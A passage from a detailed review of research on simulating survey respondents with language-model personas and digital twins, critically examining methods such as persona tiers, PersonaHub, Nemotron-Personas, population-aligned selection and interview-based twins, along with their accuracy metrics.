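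The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the models had almost certainly seen those results in training. This leakage evidently did not help much, perhaps because a model can recall who won Wyoming without using that fact when it answers as one resident.

Li and colleagues measure the match with an alignment score, which is one minus the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real support for a candidate. With two candidates, that distance is the difference between the simulated and real vote shares. If 42 per cent of a state voted Democratic and the simulation gives 62 per cent, the distance is 0.20 and the score is 0.80. If every persona votes Democratic, the score falls to 0.42. A simulation that leans 20 points too far right also gets 0.80, so only the maps show the direction of the error. A high score is also easy to get. Tossing a coin for each voter in this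 state would score 0.92, which is above the highest mark on the axis of Li and colleagues' plot, 0.9.

In all four tiers, the personas represent residents, but election results come only from people who voted. Some of the error in each tier could therefore remain even if the model predicted every resident's preference correctly. This mismatch can't explain the drift, however, because the residents are the same throughout.

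Li and colleagues also wrote 20 questions on climate, consumer choices, education, entertainment and technology. As the personas became more detailed, more of them preferred a $35,000 car with low emissions to a $25,000 car with higher ones, called the liberal arts the most valuable field of study, and chose *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

No human sample answered these questions, so the results can't show which tier is closest to the public. Perhaps the census personas favour the cheap car too much and the biographies correct for it. But the tiers all represent the same people, so they can't all be right when their results differ. If one puts support for an option at 30 per cent and another at 70, at least one of them is off by 20 points or more.

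OpinionQA, the set of Pew questions from Santurkar and colleagues' study, includes human answers. Li and colleagues ran its first 500 questions and ranked 15 topics by how much the alignment score varied between tiers. The ranking shows that the choice of tier matters more on some topics than on others. It doesn't establish that biographies are the least accurate tier outside elections, because the variance doesn't show which tier did worst.

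### Bad writing or bad acting?

Each of the six models also voted as the personas that the others had written, which gives 36 pairings of writer and actor. Li and colleagues conclude from these runs that the bias is universal. That is a strong claim to base on six models, four of which are Llama models or further-trained versions of one.

The pairings keep the question and the census facts the same for each actor from tier to tier, so the change in the vote must come from the added text. The runs also make it unlikely that the drift occurs only when a model reads its own prose. But they don't show why the text changes the vote.

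Suppose that half of a state's voters are Republicans, but a simulation produces a Republican share of 30 per cent. The model might have written only 30 conservative biographies in every 100, and the actor might have voted as each biography implied. Or the model might have written the correct 50, and the actor might have voted Republican for only 30 of them. More representative biographies would fix the first problem but not the second, because the actor would give the wrong result even with the true life stories of real voters.

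Li and colleagues present their finding as a bias in how a model writes personas, whereas earlier research had studied bias in how a model acts as them. Researchers could separate the two by counting the political views in the third-tier tables before any model votes, or by having a model act from biographies of real people whose votes are known. Anyone can do the first check, because the Columbia group has published its personas. The check matters beyond their own study because other researchers have started to reuse those personas. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) has a newer model answer as personas from three of the four tiers.

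Li and colleagues suspect that the tone of the biographies is the cause. They used TextBlob, a program that rates text by looking up its words in a scored list, and found that the more detailed personas were more positive and more subjective. Biographies of people in Florida were full of words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and contained little about hardship.

Some of this increase is unavoidable, since a table entry like "employed full-time" has no tone and a paragraph of prose usually does. It is also unclear why a positive tone would produce Democratic votes, since a cheerful biography about family, work and pride could easily describe a Republican. A direct test would be to rewrite the biographies in neutral language, keep the facts the same, and rerun the simulated election.

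*A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on how well a language model acts as personas that no language model wrote. It used a statistical method to build personas from census and commercial data, and GPT-4o then simulated their votes in 21 states in the 2020 election. The simulated Republican share was 22.8 points too low on average. The average signed error was exactly as large as the average absolute error, so the share was too low in every state.

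A model can therefore skew the vote far to the left even without biographies, but the skew isn't always in that direction. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographics of real ANES respondents from 2016, its answers put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 63 per cent, against 48 per cent in reality.

Their remedy also suggests that model-written content doesn't always make simulations worse. Adding the parties' policies and the candidates' backgrounds to the prompt reduced the average error in the states from 22.8 to 15.0 points. When GPT-4o also placed each persona on a scale from very liberal to very conservative before voting, the error fell to 5.2 points and the lean nearly disappeared. The ideology label was model-written too, but it bears directly on the vote and came from a list that included conservative options. The kind of content a model adds may therefore matter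 more than the amount. The final figure probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, though, because the researchers refined it on an election whose result they knew.

Another option is to write the correction into the persona, as *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) does for South Korean voters. Its moderate personas are written as people who have voted for both camps, judge candidates on quality and are about equally likely to choose either side. This may well improve the totals, but an even split among the moderates can't then count as a finding, because the researchers partly built it in.

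### People invented from a personality test

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, come closer to observing the writing alone. They started with 826 copies of a 24-question personality test, which GPT-4o had filled in while simulating a group of young people, about four-fifths of them women. Five models read each completed test and invented a person to match, including the person's age, gender, race, religion and politics. The researchers then simply counted the results, here in per cent:

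| Writer | Women | White | Conservative | Centrist | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 89 | 0 | 75 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 99 | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 62 | 1 | 91 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 33 | 2 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 99 | 43 | 10 | 37 |

All five models received the same tests, so the differences between the rows come from the models. The invented people were on average about 30 years old and mostly lived in large American cities. None were Muslim or Jewish, and at most 1 per cent were Black. Amidei and colleagues repeated the exercise ten times and got nearly the same percentages each time, so generating more people would not have made the populations more diverse.

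The models were not told to represent a particular country, so these figures are not errors against a census. They show what a model fills in when the prompt doesn't specify it. In the election study, biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B turned every state Democratic, but here the same model invented more conservatives than progressives. Although the inputs were very different, this makes it less plausible that the model writes liberals whatever the input. Some of the drift in the election study may instead have come from role-playing the personas rather than writing them.

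Amidei and colleagues then changed the tests so that every person had the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29 to 89 per cent with GPT-4o and from 3 to 97 per cent with Claude. The researchers know of no study that links the trait to being non-binary, and they warn that the models may be reproducing a harmful stereotype. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of atheists rose from 2 to 80 per cent and no conservatives remained.

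Checking only the personality scores would miss all this. When the personas took the personality test again, their scores were close to the original ones, but this is weak evidence of realism because many descriptions repeated the test nearly word for word. For example, one persona "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", and a test item is about whether the person tends to keep in the background on social occasions.

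### Public collections

Researchers can also download personas. Ge, Chan and colleagues built the largest collection, PersonaHub, at the technology company Tencent and described it in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024). A model reads a web page and describes who would be likely to write, read, like or dislike it. For example, a guideline on injections for children leads to a paediatric nurse. The model then names people with a close relationship to the nurse, such as a chronically ill child, and repeats this step up to six times to reach people who leave few traces on the web. Software then removes near-duplicates, leaving 1,015,863,523 personas.

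Removing duplicates made sense for Ge and colleagues, who wanted varied personas for generating training data such as maths problems. But if ten thousand web pages produce nearly the same nurse, only one or a few of those nurses will remain, so the number of nurses in PersonaHub doesn't indicate how common nurses are. A random draw from the collection is therefore not a sample of any population, however large the collection is.

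The chip company Nvidia starts from official statistics instead. Its Nemotron-Personas collection covers seven countries, and Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, describe how they build each person:

1. Draw scores for five personality traits from a bell curve, and attach a short description to each.
2. Draw age, sex, marital status, education, occupation and place of residence from a statistical model of the population.
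3. Have a language model write a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies that fit.
4. Have a language model turn the result into nine descriptions, including one each for work, money, health, sport and food.

Nvidia counts every description as a persona, so the nine million personas in the extended US dataset describe one million people.

The statistical model in step 2 is a probabilistic graphical model, which assembles a joint distribution from smaller pieces. It might draw age and sex first, then an education that is likely for someone of that age and sex, and then an occupation. This keeps most impossible people out, but official tables don't cross every trait with every other, so the model needs shortcuts. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) gives an example:

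P(occupation | education, age, sex, postcode) = P(occupation | education, age, sex)

Under this assumption, a 45-year-old man with only a high-school education is as likely to be a farm worker in Manhattan as in rural Iowa. Meyer and Corneil also draw everyone's personality scores from the same distribution, although studies of real people find higher neuroticism among women.

These faults are small compared with those in personas that a language model writes unaided. According to NVIDIA, models tend to generate ages in a bell curve, while the ages in its dataset follow the population's actual distribution. The dataset also reproduces differences in education between states. NVIDIA mainly uses the personas to diversify its models' training data, but *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) also presents them as controlled test populations.

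Census grounding only partly solves the problem that Li and colleagues found. Their biographies also started from accurate census facts, but the simulated votes still drifted. Nvidia's method also draws education and occupation from statistics, so a model has one less opportunity to skew the population. But a model still writes the hobbies and ambitions, and the dataset has no fields for party, ideology, religion or income. A pollster who uses Nemotron-Personas will get roughly the right number of divorced electricians over 60, but will have to let a model guess their politics from their taste in sport and food.

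The pollster could instead keep the statistical columns, discard the prose and add attitudes estimated from interviews, as Verasight did. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) supports the general idea, finding that synthetic personas are useful mainly when they include evidence of how people behave, provided those people represent the target population.

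## Choosing personas so that their answers match human data

In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues turn real people's posts from blogs, Reddit and Twitter into a large pool of personas, rather than having a language model invent people. They have a language model take a personality test as each persona, then choose personas whose answers, taken together, resemble those of a million human test-takers.

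Hu and colleagues use this last step to correct for the bias towards frequent posters. Pollsters would weight by characteristics such as age and education, but many people never state these in their posts, so Hu and colleagues derive weights from the personality test instead. Building personas from survey respondents avoids this problem. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), each persona keeps the survey weight of the respondent it is based on.

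### From 136 million posts to 160,000 personas

The first part of the method has five steps:

1. Collect the posts. The blogs come from a research collection published in 2006, and the Reddit posts from 50 forums on subjects such as health, identity and culture.
2. Remove bots, retweets and short posts, then have Llama 3.3 70B delete links, hashtags and other clutter without rephrasing the text.
3. Have the same model label each post for quality and harmlessness. Only harmless posts that reveal something substantial about a person's life or thoughts go further.
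4. Combine each author's posts and have the model describe the author in at most 100 words, using only facts that the posts support.
5. Have a model score each persona from 1 to 10 for accuracy, coverage, clarity, relevance and overall quality. A persona needs more than 8 overall and more than 7 on everything else.

| Source | Posts collected | Posts left after step 3 | Personas left after step 5 |
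|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 47,200,000 | 2,800,000 | 75,661 |
| Twitter | 88,100,000 | 673,000 | 54,010 |
| Blogs | 681,000 | 368,000 | 30,738 |

One of the resulting personas is a young adult in Penticton, Canada, probably a woman, who often starts her day with yoga or a walk and struggles with her energy because of early shifts. Four annotators compared 210 such personas with the posts they were based on and judged 208 faithful.

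Each filter changes who is in the pool, so the pool can be unrepresentative even if the personas are faithful to the posts. Step 3 favours people who write about their own lives and removes some accounts of violence and conflict. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this can under-represent adversity, which was also scarce in the model-written biographies that Li and colleagues studied. The minimum length for tweets was 300 characters, although ordinary accounts can post only 280, and fewer than 2 per cent of the tweets passed step 2. The blog collection covers about 19,000 bloggers but yielded more than 30,000 personas, so some people are probably in the pool more than once.

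### Finding the personas that are too rare

The personality test is a public questionnaire with 50 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. It measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A model's answers as persona i form a list of 50 numbers, xᵢ. The reference distribution consists of one such list, yⱼ, for each of 1,015,341 people in 223 countries and regions.

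The next step estimates how common each persona's pattern of answers is among the M people and among the N personas:

r_human(x) = (1/M) Σⱼ φ(x − yⱼ)

r_persona(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(x − xᵢ)

wᵢ = r_human(xᵢ) ÷ r_persona(xᵢ)

Here φ is a bell curve in 50 dimensions. The first formula centers a copy of φ on each person's set of answers and averages the heights of all the copies at the point x, so the density is high where many people answered similarly. The second formula does the same for the personas. The ratio wᵢ is above 1 if answers like persona i's are more common among people than among the personas, which means the pool has too few personas of that kind.

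Hu and colleagues rank the personas by this ratio and keep the top 70 per cent, about 112,000 of them. A pool with only two types of persona shows what this achieves:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Personas in a pool of 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Share of humans | 50% | 50% |
| Density ratio | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Personas left after keeping the top 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Number × ratio | 80 × 0.625 = 50 | 20 × 2.5 = 50 |

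Keeping the top 70 removes 30 As and no Bs, but B's share rises only from 20 to about 29 per cent. Drawing personas with probability proportional to their ratios works better, as the last row shows. The two types then have equal total weight, so on average half of the draws are Bs. This is importance sampling, the term used in the paper's abstract. A cut-off uses the ratios only to rank the personas, so it would keep the same ones whether B's ratio was 2.5 or 25.

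The ratios may also be unreliable with so many questions. At the default bell-curve width of 0.2, a person who differs from a persona by one point on a single question adds about 1/270,000 as much to the density as a person with identical answers. If all 50 answers enter the formula directly, a persona's ratio therefore depends almost entirely on the few people closest to it and is a poor measure of how common its type is. In practice, changing the width to anything from 0.1 to 0.5 had almost no effect on the final match.

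### Pairing personas with people

The second stage has to make up the rest of the difference, which in the example means raising B from 29 to 50 per cent. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. (The Wasserstein distance comes from the same theory.) The cost of pairing persona i with person j is:

Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ ωₖ (xᵢₖ − yⱼₖ)²

This takes the difference between their answers to each question k, squares it, multiplies it by the question's importance ωₖ, and adds up the results. A transport plan Γ then specifies how much of each persona to pair with each person. Every persona must give out the same total amount, and every person must receive the same total amount. Among the plans that meet these conditions, the method looks for the one that minimises:

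Σᵢⱼ Γᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ Γᵢⱼ (log Γᵢⱼ − 1)

The first term is the total cost of the pairings. The second, the entropic term, penalises plans that concentrate on a few pairs and makes the problem much quicker to solve. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts from a table of the values exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), which are large for similar pairs. It rescales each row to the total required for that persona, then each column to the total required for that person, and repeats this 250 times. A full table of personas and people would have more than 100 billion cells, so Hu and colleagues work in batches of 10,000.

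The plan doesn't directly show which personas to keep, because it requires all of them to give out the same amount. Hu and colleagues therefore look at what each persona's pairings cost. If c̄ᵢ is the average cost for persona i, its weight is:

wᵢ = exp(−c̄ᵢ / τ)

A persona that the plan pairs with very similar people gets a weight near 1. The weight falls as the people become less similar to the persona, at a rate set by τ. The researchers divide the weights by their sum to get probabilities, then use these to draw 5,000 personas.

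In the example, 50 As and 20 Bs are left. An even split would need 35 of each, so the 20 Bs all go to B people, and the As have to cover the remaining 15 places. Each A therefore has 30 per cent of its pairings with people unlike it. If such a mismatch costs 1, and leaving aside the entropic term, the average cost is 0.3 for an A and zero for a B. The result depends on τ:

| τ | Weight of each A | Weight of each B | Expected share of B |
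|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.33 | 0.40 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 89% |

The costs correctly reflect that A is too common, but the formula doesn't ensure that the correction stops at half. The weights are a heuristic, and the sample matches the human distribution only if τ happens to suit the data. Hu and colleagues vary five other settings in their sensitivity tests, but not τ.

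How closely a persona matches the human data is also an imperfect sign of whether it is worth keeping. The persona closest to an unusual group of people may still be quite unlike them, so it will probably be dropped, leaving no persona to represent the group.

Even so, the second stage helped in practice. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the responding model, the average Wasserstein distance per trait was 0.222 for randomly chosen personas, 0.183 after the first stage and 0.162 after both. Two selection methods from an earlier simulation framework, SocioVerse, reached 0.206 and 0.199. The second stage may account for most of the improvement, since the distance was still about 0.17 when the first stage removed only 5 per cent of the pool. The comparison doesn't include drawing personas in proportion to the density ratios, which solved the example exactly. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models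 for Population Simulation* offers another alternative, drawing personas according to weights learned from data.

### How much the selection adds

Hu and colleagues compared their personas with six public collections, including PersonaHub and Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas, and with personas that GPT-4o wrote. The first two columns of results show the average of four measures of the distance between human and simulated answers. These averages have no natural unit, so they are useful only for comparing rows. The Big Five column covers answers from three models: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3 70B and Microsoft's Phi-4. The next column covers three questionnaires that were not used to select the personas, which measure concern for future consequences, perseverance, and traits associated with firstborn children.

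| Personas | Big Five | Other questionnaires | Error in correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | | |
| Tulu 3 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| PersonaHub | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| AlignX | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Google Synthetic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Bavard | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Hu and colleagues, random selection | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
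| Hu and colleagues, aligned selection | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The personas in the last two rows come from the same pool, so the difference between the rows is the effect of selection. Selection reduces the error by 29 per cent on the Big Five test, which the researchers used to choose the personas, but by only 5 per cent on the other questionnaires. On those other questionnaires, Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 33 per cent over the best public collection. Random selection from their pool achieves nearly nine-tenths of that improvement, so most of it comes from the pool itself, whose personas are drawn from real people's posts.

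Over five repeated runs, aligned personas did slightly better than random ones on nearly every measure, although one of the distances for perseverance was practically the same. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 71.6 to 72.3 per cent, on SocSci, a set of questions from social science experiments.

Selection improved other people's personas more than Hu and colleagues' own. It raised accuracy on SocSci by about two percentage points each for Bavard, Google Synthetic and Nemotron-Personas. Nemotron-Personas reached 71.2 per cent, close to the 71.6 per cent of Hu and colleagues' random personas. A user who already has a large collection of personas could therefore benefit from the method without mining any posts.

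The last column shows the error in the joint distribution, measured as the average difference between human and simulated correlations. Correlations can only run from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.37 is large. A real correlation of 0.3 could come out as 0.67 or −0.07. On the Big Five test itself, selection reduced the error only from 0.44 to 0.42. Correlations between these traits are usually weaker than 0.4 in human data, so a simulation with uncorrelated traits would probably do better. These personas are therefore unreliable for studying which traits go together, even though their trait scores match the human distribution better than those of any other collection in the table.

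The human data are also limited. The million people took the test in English on a website, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is self-selected. To support their choice of the Big Five data, they repeated the persona selection with each of the three smaller questionnaires as the reference, and found that the Big Five data gave the best results on the other questionnaires. Selecting with the smaller references was hardly better than selecting at random, and sometimes slightly worse, so the choice of reference matters a great deal. But the firstborn questionnaire comes from the same website as the Big Five data. Good results on it indicate that the match carries over to other traits of people who take online personality tests, but are only weak evidence about people who don't.

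### Correcting for the model as well as the pool

The method measures only how a particular model answers in a persona's role, not the persona's personality. In Argyle and colleagues' formula, P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), selection changes P(B), the mix of backstories, but can't change P(V | B), the model's answers given a backstory. If those answers are wrong, selection will distort the mix to compensate.

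Suppose that half of all people are outgoing and half are shy, and that the pool of personas has the same mix. Among real people, 80 per cent of the outgoing and 20 per cent of the shy agree that they start conversations, which makes 50 per cent overall. The model overstates agreement, answering yes for every outgoing persona and 40 per cent of shy ones, or 70 per cent overall. To bring the total down to 50 per cent, selection must reduce outgoing personas to a sixth of the simulated population. If a researcher then asks who plans to go to a party, the simulated total will be 30 per cent when it should be 50, even if the model correctly answers yes for 80 per cent of outgoing personas and 20 per cent of shy ones.

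With randomly chosen personas from the same pool, the average Wasserstein distance from the human data on the Big Five test was 0.12 for Phi-4, 0.22 for Qwen and 0.27 for Llama. The personas describe the same people, so the differences come from the models. Selecting personas to match the human data reduced the distance by about a quarter for Qwen and Llama but by only 5 per cent for Phi-4.

Hu and colleagues showed that rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the options barely changed how well the answers matched the human data. A direct test of whether an aligned population stays aligned when a user upgrades the model would choose personas with one model and have a different one answer as them. The researchers did try a newer model, GPT-5.5, which fitted the human data better than Qwen, but they gave it randomly chosen Nemotron personas, so the result doesn't answer this question.

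### From personality to opinions

Most users of simulated populations want to know about opinions or behaviour, and two people with the same personality scores can vote for different parties. To connect the two, Hu and colleagues cite a mathematical bound, in which f is an outcome that depends on the test answers:

|E_human[f] − E_persona[f]| ≤ L × W

If the same f applies to people and personas, and f changes by at most L for each unit of change in the answers, the average outcome among personas differs from the human average by at most L times the Wasserstein distance W. A close match on personality then guarantees a close match on f. There is no such guarantee for an outcome like voting, because a real person's vote also depends on income, religion and family, and a model may connect personality to voting differently than people do.

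Hu and colleagues chose the Big Five because it covers basic traits and has by far the most human data, though they don't argue that personality determines everything. They add a further step for users who need a particular group. The user describes the group in ordinary language, for example by asking for a persona from Hong Kong. An embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, retrieves the closest personas. Qwen2.5-72B then rewrites them to fit the group.

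To train the embedding model, the researchers had a language model write a detailed and a broad request for each persona. Training minimises this loss, where s is the similarity between a request q and a persona, p⁺ is the persona behind the request, and each p⁻ is a persona that doesn't fit it:

Loss = −log [ exp(s(q, p⁺)) ÷ (exp(s(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(s(q, p⁻))) ]

The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to zero, when the request is much more similar to the right persona than to the wrong ones.

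The rewriting brings back some of the problems of invented personas. One original persona is a 25-year-old man who is saving for a house with his wife and values work-life balance. The German version, Markus from Munich, also supports welfare policies and puts collective well-being above individualism. The prompts specify "typical views on family life, work-life balance, and social welfare" for Germany and mainstream perspectives for the United States. If every persona has to be typical, the population will have too few people with unusual views.

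Four annotators found possible stereotyping in only 9 of 210 rewritten personas. But they judged the personas one at a time, and a thousand German personas could each be plausible and still have nearly the same opinions.

Hu and colleagues tested the rewritten personas on a health survey of US high-school students and on the World Values Survey. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance:

| Survey | Best public collection | Unselected pool | Retrieved and rewritten |
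|---|---|---|---|
| US high-school students | 0.457 | 0.442 | 0.290 |
| World Values Survey, East Asia | 0.814 | 0.800 | 0.784 |
| World Values Survey, North America | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.774 |
| World Values Survey, Western Europe | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.790 |

The error fell by a third for the students, but by only 2 to 7 per cent on the World Values Survey, which is the closest of these tests to an opinion poll. The larger gain may come simply from telling the model to answer as a teenager, which probably helps a lot on a survey of teenagers. The rewriting turns the personas into Americans aged 14 to 18. The woman in Penticton, for example, becomes Alex, a 16-year-old on a Californian track team. Hu and colleagues didn't rewrite randomly chosen personas for comparison, so it is unclear how much the retrieval or the earlier alignment contributed.

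In *Synthia*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues also build personas from social media posts, using Bluesky, but they evaluate them on opinion surveys and report a closer match to human data than earlier methods achieved. Hu and colleagues compared 1,000 Synthia personas with 1,000 of their own and found that their own were closer to the human data on all four personality questionnaires. They didn't include an opinion survey, so the comparison doesn't show which collection is better for polling.

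## Digital twins built from interviews and long surveys

Hu and colleagues could check whether their personas resembled a population, but not whether any of them answered like its author, because the bloggers and Reddit users had never taken the personality test. A digital twin makes that check possible, because the person it is built from can answer the same questions. (Pew and Verasight used the same name for agents with much thinner profiles.)

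The best-known digital twins come from Stanford University. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate 1,052 American adults in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, later retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. A 2026 revision repeated the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Two hours with an automated interviewer

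A survey firm recruited the participants online, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each then talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. Its script came from the American Voices Project, an earlier study of life in the United States, so the researchers couldn't tailor the questions to their own tests. The interviewer began by asking for the participant's life story and went on to subjects such as work, race and experiences of arrest. After each answer, a language model decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

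They then completed four sets of tests, and repeated them two weeks later:

- The core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes.
- A 44-question Big Five personality test.
- Five economic games with real money, such as dividing $5 with another participant.
- Five published social science experiments.

To create a twin, the researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt, added up to four questions with their answer options, and told the model to predict how this person had answered. For comparison, they also tested prompts with only five demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party), only the person's answers to other survey questions, or both the transcript and those answers. They always removed the answer the model had to predict, and dropped 27 GSS questions that closely resembled a question in the interview.

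| Basis of the prediction | GSS answers matched | Big Five error (scale of 1 to 5) | Error in games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

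The demographic twins did barely better on the GSS than a rule that gives everybody the most common answer. An interview added nine percentage points, and so did the survey answers. Using both added another three points, so the two sources overlap only partly.

In the economic games, the extra information didn't help. None of the twins predicted people's choices clearly better than the average choice did, and the twins' choices were closer than people's to the ones that earn the most money. How people describe themselves in an interview may be a poor guide to what they do with small sums of money.

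Interviews improve predictions mainly through the facts they contain. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts state the answers to about 10 per cent of GSS questions and give a basis for inferring the answers to another 40 per cent. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removes the participants' way of speaking, reduced accuracy only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Deleting a random 80 per cent of each transcript reduced it to 67.1 per cent, so a fifth of the material kept about three-quarters of the gain in accuracy over using demographic data. A 25-minute interview might give less accurate results, however, because the random fifth came from all parts of a two-hour conversation.

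### Normalised accuracy

The first version of the study became known for a different number. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief, reports that the agents replicated people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people replicated their own. This is normalised accuracy:

Normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin matches ÷ share of answers the person repeats two weeks later

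If a woman gives the same answer to 80 of 100 questions when asked again two weeks later, and her twin matches 68 of her original answers, the twin's normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85 per cent. Dividing by her own consistency makes sense because a twin can't reasonably be expected to predict answers that she doesn't stick to herself.

But the ratio makes a twin look more impressive than it is, because a method can score well without using any information about the individual. Dividing the figures in the table by 79.5 gives 87 per cent for the interview twins and 92 per cent for those with both sources, but also 75 per cent for the rule that always picks the most common answer. A fairer scale might set 0 per cent at that rule's accuracy and 100 per cent at the person's own consistency. On this scale, the demographic twins score 5 per cent, the interview twins 50 and the combined twins 67.

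The ratio also depends on how consistent people are. If another participant repeats only 60 answers and the twin matches 51, the score is again 85 per cent, although the twin gets nearly half the questions wrong.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100 per cent, so a score of 100 doesn't mean that the twin is a perfect copy. If someone agrees with a statement on four days out of five, two of their answers given on different days will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always agrees with the statement will match the person's answer 80 per cent of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 118 per cent (80/68).

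### New questions for the same people

Stanford hasn't released the interviews, so other researchers needed their own data. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from a group at Columbia University. In early 2025, the group paid 2,058 Americans $37 each to answer more than 500 questions in four sessions, which took nearly two and a half hours in total. Most of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases in judgement, and willingness to buy 40 products.

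The researchers kept the experiments and product questions out of the twins' prompts and used them to test the twins. In the last session, participants answered these questions again and matched their earlier answers with 82 per cent accuracy, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The twins scored about 72 per cent. Dividing that by the participants' own score gives a normalised accuracy of 88 per cent, slightly above Stanford's original figure.

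Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, later reconstructed this test and added a baseline that predicts each person's answer to a question by averaging the other participants' answers. The baseline used no information about the individual and reached 93 per cent of people's own consistency, while the twins, which had hundreds of answers from each person, reached 89 per cent.

The Columbia group meanwhile ran a much harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited the same participants to 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and asked their twins the same questions. In total, 1,784 people took part in at least one study. The researchers preregistered all 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with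 the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers for each outcome.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

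The full record made no statistically significant difference to accuracy compared with demographics. It improved the correlation, but only to a weak 0.197. A correlation of this size can still be of some use in a later stage of analysis that also has real answers. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying ten people.

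An accuracy of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2 are compatible because they measure different things. Accuracy depends on how far the twin's answer is from the person's. Correlation depends on whether the twins of people who answer above the average also answer above the average. Imagine a seven-point question on which half of the participants answer 4 and the other half 6:

| Twins' answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
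|---|---|---|
| 5 for everybody | 0.83 | None |
| 2 for the first half, 4 for the second | 0.67 | 1 |

The first set of twins is never off by more than a point, but its answers don't distinguish one person from another, while the second set's answers rank people perfectly despite all being off by two points. People's answers to most questions cluster together, so a guess near the average is rarely far off, and even random answers score 0.629 in the table of results.

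The correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people, separately for each question. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across questions, separately for each person. Almost everybody agrees with certain statements and disagrees with certain others, so a twin that only gives the average answer to each question will do well on that second measure.

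In the new studies, the twins also reproduced the classic finding that people tend to stay with a preselected option, but showed no such effect in a newly designed experiment on the same tendency. The classic result had probably leaked into their answers from the model's training data. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to answer more accurately than the people they represented, even though their prompts included those people's scores on cognitive tests.

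The newer models GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1, the model used for the main results. A summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full record.

### What the twins miss

People's own inconsistency could in principle explain the weak correlations, since no twin can predict an answer that changes at random. Ahn and colleagues tested this with the questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. They treated each answer as a sum:

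Answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's reaction to this question + noise

Someone who gives higher ratings than other people on most questions has a high general tendency. If the same person rates one policy unusually low, and does so again four weeks later, that is a stable reaction to the question. Any change in their answers between the two occasions is noise.

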